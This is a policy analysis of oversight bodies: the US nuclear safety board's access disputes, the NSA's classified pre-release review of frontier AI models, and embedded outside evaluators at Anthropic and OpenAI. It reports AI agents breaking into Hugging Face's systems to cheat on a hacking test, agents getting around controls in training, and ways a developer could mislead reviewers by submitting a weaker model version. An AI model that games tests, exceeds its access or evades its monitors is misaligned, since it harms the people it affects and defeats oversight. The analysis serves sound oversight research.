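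The memo is partly correct, since the board agrees that it doesn't oversee weapon design. But the memo leaves out the next sentence of the statute, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work. The two sides mostly disagree about who decides where the board's authority ends, and the law's wording clearly favours the board.

By July the board had counted eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". One denial was for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles weapons. The other seven were for routine information, such as standing meetings, regular site reports and schedules of upcoming work.

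Losing the routine information may be the more serious problem. An inspector who sits in on a weekly meeting can hear about a fault that nobody thought to report, while one who gets only the documents they request has to know about the fault already. Overseers in Britain and Canada also struggled to find problems they had no reason to look for.

DOE kept sending some site reports but blacked out passages it said were about non-nuclear matters. The board can't tell whether a missing passage was about a canteen or a fire door next to a plutonium store. But DOE can reasonably object to a board that sets its own limits. A neutral reader, perhaps from GAO, could check a sample of the redactions for both of them.

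The board asked the Secretary to explain DOE's position by 30 May, and he hadn't replied when it reported to Congress on 10 July. The board didn't mention using a subpoena in either letter. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), a public staff report, describes a meeting with DOE's local lawyer about the refusals. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still couldn't get everything it wanted from the Nevada site.

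### A board with one member

The board is poorly placed to fight back because four of its five seats are empty. It hasn't had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). It lost its three-member quorum in October 2023 and again in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left in October 2025, making Patricia Lee the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). Her term ends in October 2027.

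Congress had tried to prepare for this. Since 2022, the chair has been able to issue recommendations and open investigations without a quorum for up to a year, if another member agrees. That year ended in January 2026, but Lee had been unable to use the power since October because there was no other member to agree. The president must also nominate someone within 180 days of a term's end or send the Senate an explanation, but the rule sets no penalty for doing neither.

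Congress made things worse with another change, in a 2019 law. Members used to stay until their successors arrived, but the law now allows this only when a member's departure would leave the board without a quorum. The board already lacked a quorum when Summers's term ended, so the exception apparently did not apply to him.

GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice", The Spokesman-Review reported. The board's formal recommendations had never bound DOE either, but they forced the Secretary to answer in public. The staff can still inspect and write reports. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the power to set reporting requirements, according to ExchangeMonitor. Some DOE officials say they don't have to answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum. The board says the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum, and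 nothing in the access rules it cites suggests otherwise.

The board has had problems besides empty seats. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that earlier reviews found the agency becoming less effective, largely because its members didn't get along. Congress had already guaranteed every member full access to information in 2013, and in 2015 it specifically barred the chair from withholding information from other members. GAO found that the agency had since fixed most of the problems but still needed a more detailed staffing plan. A board of technical experts can still be dysfunctional, and a chair who controls what other members read can weaken its oversight.

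### Cost, delay and risk

People who run hazardous plants often complain that safety reviewers add more cost and delay than the risk justifies. DOE's memo suggests the same complaint by reminding managers that the board must assess risk and feasibility, and that its staff can't order changes during operations. The board's reviews do impose a burden. For one review of electrical testers at Pantex, its staff asked three organizations for 33 documents. DOE paused that review in March 2026 while it considered whether the board had the authority to conduct it.

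But the testers are there to protect workers from a serious accident, since stray electricity can be dangerous in a nuclear explosive. The board also argues that finding problems early saves money and time. That seems plausible for the Nevada laboratory, where DOE plans an expansion. If the faults are active, designing the new equipment to withstand them would cost much less than replacing it later.

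Neither DOE's memo nor the board's letters quantify any of this. An invented example shows why doing so would be hard. Suppose a $20 million upgrade would prevent a fire that would do $500 million of damage. If the chance of that fire is one in 1,000 each year, or about 3% over thirty years, the upgrade prevents roughly $15 million of expected damage and isn't worth the money. If the chance is one in 500 each year, the upgrade prevents about $29 million and is worth it. Engineers can easily disagree by a factor of two about the probability of such a rare event. An operator under pressure to produce has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, while a safety board has a reason to prefer the higher one.

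Congress has given some weight to DOE's concern. Since 2013 the board has had to specifically assess risk in its recommendations when there is enough data. The complaint about delay is weaker, because the board can't hold up construction.

In August 2026, DOE announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four. DOE says this replaces box-ticking with accountability for results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked DOE's inspector general to investigate whether the changes weaken safety and how much contractors influenced them. A month before the announcement, the board had told Congress that DOE was withholding many draft safety rules from it. The board may therefore have seen some of the new rules only after they took effect, when it was harder to get them changed.

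### How a software developer differs

A public duty to reply would be fairly easy to copy for AI developers. But unlike the Energy Secretary, a company's chief executive usually doesn't have to answer to Congress, so a law would have to create the duty and a penalty for ignoring it. DOE has left letters unanswered, which suggests that the penalty matters.

The board's timetable would be too slow for reviewing frontier AI. A careful finding about geological faults under Nevada stays useful because the faults will still be there in ten years. An AI developer can retrain a model or change its safeguards within weeks, and might release a new version before the formal exchange of letters had finished. Inspectors would need continuous access to the developer's work, and the developer would need to answer some findings within days.

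Nuclear engineers also have well-established methods for calculating whether a building will survive an earthquake. Researchers agree much less on how to show that an AI model's safeguards will hold, so a board reviewing AI would often have to defend its testing methods as well as its findings.

AI models are easier to test than nuclear facilities, though. Nobody can start a fire in a tritium plant to test its safety, so the safety board has to rely on calculations and past accidents. Evaluators can attack a copy of an AI model thousands of times in an isolated system, as long as the developer gives them the version it plans to use.

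## The classified US review of frontier AI models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the main decision. Courts and boards have spent decades trying to oversee the NSA's secret work, but the order doesn't provide for anyone outside the executive branch to check the NSA's decisions in these reviews.

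### What the order sets up

The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Most readers take this to mean that the Director decides which models are covered, though the wording could also mean that the Director sets the threshold.
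3. A developer can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public release may be later still. The test covers only hacking, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't make a model qualify.

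The order says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they "can't decline the label", as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model did.

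An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

### What is known about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is probably the best model to follow through the process, although OpenAI released it to the public in July, before the process was ready. Agencies had until 1 August to finish the test and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

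*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week "gated" rollout of the model. De Mooy writes that about 100 organizations had approved access under the government's informal process by early August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. In her view, the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and companies probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The rollout and the July release are public facts, but the companies' reasons are her inference.

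The test and its threshold are secret. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, so his remarks don't show whether the NSA tested GPT-5.6, labelled it or asked OpenAI to change anything. De Mooy adds that the episode left basic questions about the 30 days unanswered, such as when they begin and what happens when they run out.

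De Mooy writes that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer. Even parts of the NSA lost access to one of them, Mythos 5, until the administration lifted the restrictions. The government can therefore stop a model, but in this case it used export law instead of the new order.

### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

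In early August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the companies under review, jointly commented on a draft, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference while developing their models. The White House reportedly agreed. Unnamed people also told Politico that the reviews would cover only American developers' top products.

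The White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration also wants American open-source AI to spread around the world. Once an open-weight model is released, the NSA can test it like anyone else, but nobody can recall it. If such a model became as good at hacking as the closed ones, the exemption would be hard to defend.

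On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to senior officials asking for a public framework. They asked how the government would classify models, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, by 2 September, with a secret annex if necessary. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who can read it.

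The secrecy has also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale reported allegations that the framework could hide corruption (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

### Whether this is licensing in practice

The order expressly does not create a licence, which is permission that a company must have before it acts. Conner still calls the system "de facto" licensing, and the argument for the term is that refusing to take part could become too expensive. The government buys AI, funds research, controls exports and decides who works on classified projects. Campus Technology notes that if the government began to expect its contractors to take part, leading developers might have little commercial choice.

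The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how this could happen more slowly. Once most large developers take part, customers and investors may start to treat the review as a normal precaution and see a company that stays out as careless. Foreign developers might also face objections from their own governments if they gave unreleased models to an American spy agency.

"Licensing" seems too strong a word for the review so far, because the one known shutdown relied on another law. But a real licensing system would be better for developers in some ways, since they would normally know the conditions in advance and could appeal a refusal. Under the current review, they may face much of the pressure of licensing without either protection.

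### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government already had a civilian body that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the government made broader agreements with technology companies, but officials weren't blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

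That month the spy agencies and the Commerce Department reportedly disagreed over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, and that he also wanted a role for Commerce.

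The order gives the spy agencies the lead and requires them only to consult Commerce. Within days, press reports said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but pointed out that CAISI's public work had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and helped businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible.

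Budd's point matters for independence too, because other researchers can't repeat a classified test to look for mistakes.

The centre is still active. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump has told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their controls during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

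### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate his administration's AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, he leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and defence undersecretary Emil Michael.

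The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days start with Trump's announcement, which is how MeriTalk (2026) appears to count them. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the charter was adopted, and so puts the deadline at 12 February.

At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

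The force is also considering making such reports mandatory. Clayton gave the example of a group of Anthropic's AI agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said companies were responsible for what their products did, and that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat".

On 3 December the force met companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary safety pledge from September. They set dates for hiring outside auditors and for reviews by their boards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

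The force may improve incident reporting, but it can't serve as an independent check on the NSA. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Michael works in the department the NSA belongs to. Clayton's office also hasn't released the surveillance court's March ruling on Section 702. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but that wouldn't give them access to the tests.

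### Could the NSA be misled, and could it refuse?

The order's text answers most of the questions that apply to any oversight body, and its answers are mostly weak.

| Question | Answer under the order |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the decision-maker? | The president chooses the NSA Director, subject to Senate approval, and can dismiss him |
| Who argues against the applicant? | Nobody has this job |
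| Who staffs the review? | The NSA and other agencies; the order requires no outside experts |
| Who controls the record? | The developer supplies the model, and the government keeps the test and the results |
| What happens at the deadline? | The developer can go ahead |
| What does the reviewer publish? | The order doesn't require it to publish anything |

The NSA has one big advantage over a surveillance judge. It can run the model and see what it does, much as the nuclear safety board's engineers could inspect the tunnels in Nevada.

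But the engineers knew they were inspecting the real tunnel, whereas the version of a model that reviewers test may not be the most capable one. Suppose the threshold is five successful break-ins out of ten, and a developer submits a model that manages three. After two more weeks of training, it manages seven. The order doesn't require the developer to tell the NSA. The developer might also submit a version that refuses most hacking requests, so that the test measures the model's safeguards rather than its ability. The order doesn't say which version the developer must provide or impose a duty of candour like the one the FBI owes the surveillance court. The framework may deal with these problems, but outsiders can't check.

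Under the order, the NSA can label a model but can't stop the developer from releasing it. To stop a release, officials would need some other power, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic. Because of the 30-day limit, an unfinished review has the same effect as a favourable one.

No court, board or expert panel reviews the NSA's decisions under the order. Congress's intelligence committees can still ask about them in private, but in August Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was among the senators asking which agencies would make the decisions.

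### Who defers to whom

The NSA could easily become too trusting of developers, because it depends on them for models. A presidential directive from June tells national security agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By August it was reportedly using the model to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The hacking ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to the NSA. If the agency wants early access to a company's next model, it has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

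Developers also know much more about their models than officials do. Semafor's columnist thinks the framework is mainly meant to give the government advance notice of what's coming. If he's right, the review is partly intelligence gathering, and nobody should treat it as a safety check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on "institutional faith" where the government could ask for evidence.

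Developers could also defer to the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, although a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. If the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, labelled a model from a company in a similar dispute, the company would struggle to tell whether the label was based on a test result or the dispute. The company might still accept a label or delay it thought was mistaken, because it couldn't see the test and had nobody to appeal to.

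A review could both miss a model's most dangerous abilities and give officials a way to pressure companies they dislike. To rule this out, someone independent would have to compare how the NSA treated companies whose models got similar scores, which nobody outside the government can currently do.

### The argument over secret tests

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers know the questions on a test, their models can learn the answers without getting better or safer in general. Scale AI, which works with CAISSI, kept its new chemistry test private for this reason. The test, *DualChem*, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, and the company ran it on about 30 models. Max Fenkell of Scale said models "overfit" to widely shared tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Overfitting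 is a real problem, though Scale does sell such tests.

A second reason to keep hacking tests secret is that a realistic test might show criminals how to measure and improve their own tools, or reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows how to exploit.

De Mooy accepts that officials should classify some technical details, but argues that this doesn't justify hiding the rules. For decades, the US government has published export control thresholds, such as those for encryption key length or chip performance. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, even though the government kept its assessment methods secret.

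The government could do the same for AI. It could announce, for example, that a model is covered if it breaks into a typical company network without human help in more than half of its attempts, but keep the test networks secret. NIST already runs a public testing programme with data that it withholds from developers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Scale also published the overall results of *DualChem* while keeping the test private.

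Developers can aim to stay just below a public threshold. This is a serious problem for thresholds based on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations used in some American proposals, because a developer can keep its training under the number and then make the model more capable with methods that need less computing power. De Mooy would therefore use such a number only to decide which models to look at first. Staying just below a threshold for hacking ability is harder if the test is secret, and a developer that deliberately made its model worse at hacking would arguably be doing what the government wanted.

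The Semafor columnist defends the government on different grounds. He compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s and thinks there isn't much of a method to hide yet. He may be right, but that is a reason to publish provisional rules and revise them often, because outside researchers are more likely to find mistakes in immature methods.

De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, an appeal to another authority, and annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She would let a developer release its model if the review deadline passed, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would reward a developer for answering questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while the government waits for an answer would mostly remove that incentive.

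Annual figures would have the same limits as the surveillance court's. Planted errors would be a better check here too. Someone could give the NSA's testers a few models with deliberately hidden hacking skills and publish the share the testers caught, while keeping the test itself secret.

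## Outside evaluators and auditors at AI companies

Outside evaluators are organisations, many of them small nonprofits, that test a developer's models or check its safety claims. Most publish at least some of their findings, whereas the NSA keeps its tests of AI models classified. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let some evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. By early December, Anthropic had given one group this access, while OpenAI had offered four groups much narrower access.

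None of these evaluators can stop a developer from training or releasing a model. Their influence depends on what they can see and what they can publish, and the developer mostly decides both.

### A few days with a finished model

Until recently, evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. The British government does some of this testing through its AI Security Institute (AISI). Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but no British law requires developers to hand over an unreleased model. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler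 and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers set the terms of evaluations in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, so it's often unclear who could stop an evaluator from publishing.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Black-box access:** evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and learn very little about how the developer built it.
- **Grey-box access:** they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and get substantial background information.
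- **White-box access:** they can examine all the internal calculations, retrain the model themselves and read comprehensive documentation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the code's three standards, which range from current best practice to more innovative methods.

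The time evaluators have matters as much as the depth of their access. If a model does something dangerous on average once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator with time to run only 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 tasks.

Outside evaluators would miss some risks even if they had unlimited time to test a finished model. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a hacking test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors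 its models, which no test of the model alone can measure.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. OpenAI first gave the team two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

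The team could study what the agents had done, but the three of them had far too much material to read. They wrote in their published report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the AI's analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The investigators had access to more evidence than they could check, so they could have missed something important, just as a judge can who reads only what the applicant sends. More time would have helped. Investigators who have to rely on AI summaries could also check a random sample of them by hand and publish the error rate, so that readers would know how far to trust the rest.

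METR has had a different problem when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For its review of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR read an unredacted draft of an internal Anthropic review. It also saw sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its assessment would depend on, but it could not publish the responses. Readers therefore had to trust METR, and METR presumably had to trust Anthropic on anything it couldn't verify. Written answers at least leave a record, which makes it riskier to give a false one.

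METR handled changes to its later findings more openly than Britain's IPCO did. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI models automating research and development. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix explaining the differences. IPCO withdrew a correct finding about Agent X after MI5 objected, and the public learned of the change only much later.

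### What Anthropic agreed to

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies and letting them publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day. But in private negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Three days later Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

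Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

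UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. Employees can therefore mention problems that METR didn't know to ask about. The US nuclear safety board's staff lost chances to hear about such problems when the Department of Energy kept them out of routine meetings.

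METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. On the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators permanently station at the largest banks. METR has similar access, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors.

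### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares their terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and internal systems, with nearly an employee's access | Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information |
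| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow topics | Anthropic must give permission |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training records | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and restricts what Apollo can report from talks with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
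| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Both companies chose METR, so the difference in its terms can't reflect doubts about its competence. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

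Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's tests catch problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The nuclear safety board's reports to Congress on denied requests serve the same purpose, and any evaluator could easily adopt the practice.

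The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The Hugging Face break-in showed how much can go wrong before a model is released, but the public won't learn what Transluce finds in models at that stage. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone other than the company's managers will read it.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts them, they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read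 the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says talking to employees matters because "they help you find your blind spots."

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow it to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but makes staff less useful as a source of warnings. A private warning from someone inside MI5 might have saved IPCO's finding about Agent X.

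OpenAI employees may already be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October the company fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI disputed their account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to reprint a CNBC report. Whoever is right, the firings give remaining employees a reason to avoid the evaluators.

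EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported a further complaint, by Apollo's head of research Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the question it set out to study.

OpenAI says no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. His judgement seems fair, and Transluce's own description of its access supports it.

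### Who pays

According to its *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and computing credits. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace.

Other arrangements are more like ordinary business deals. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture seems not to meet that standard. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at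 OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money is still not fully independent, because the developer chooses whom to invite back. If the evaluator writes a harsh report, it may lose access to the next model, and with it much of its purpose. The evidence on how this kind of dependence affects auditors is much better for factory inspections than for AI evaluations.

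### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups.

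Nothing changed for the comparison group. For the other plants, the researchers:

- assigned auditors at random,
- paid them a fixed fee from a central pool,
- sent independent engineers to repeat some of their measurements, and
- in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The researchers compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements of pollution in both groups. In the comparison group, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit.

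Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the results probably reflect the working conditions rather than the honesty of particular firms. Random assignment may have helped because auditors no longer needed to please a plant to get hired again, and the repeat measurements may have made them afraid of getting caught. But every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed or whether any would have worked alone.

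### Copying the reforms with only a few evaluators

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and it could pay evaluators at fixed rates. This wouldn't require more evaluators than there are now.

Evaluators specialise, which makes it harder to assign them at random. SecureBio can't easily replace Apollo in a study of deception, and if only one group can do a job, there is no other group to choose. AI companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would reduce the choice further. But even with only two qualified groups, choosing between them at random would stop the developer from picking its own evaluator.

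Randomly choosing what to examine would need no extra evaluators. An evaluator could pick a training run by lottery from a complete list, instead of studying the one the developer offers. A developer that wanted to hide a problem would then have to hide it in every run where it occurred.

Repeat measurements would also work with few evaluators if a second group repeated only a small random sample of the first group's tests. The second group would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to older versions partly so that others can repeat the tests.

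The Gujarat results may not transfer well to AI, though. Plants there had to get audits, and the regulator could punish those that exceeded pollution limits. AI developers can turn an evaluator away, and most AI risks have no agreed limit. The auditors in Gujarat also knew how to measure pollution but often misreported it. METR and Apollo seem more likely to miss a problem because they saw too little than to misreport one, and paying them from a central pool wouldn't fix that.

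### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe only the access an evaluator gets.

At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

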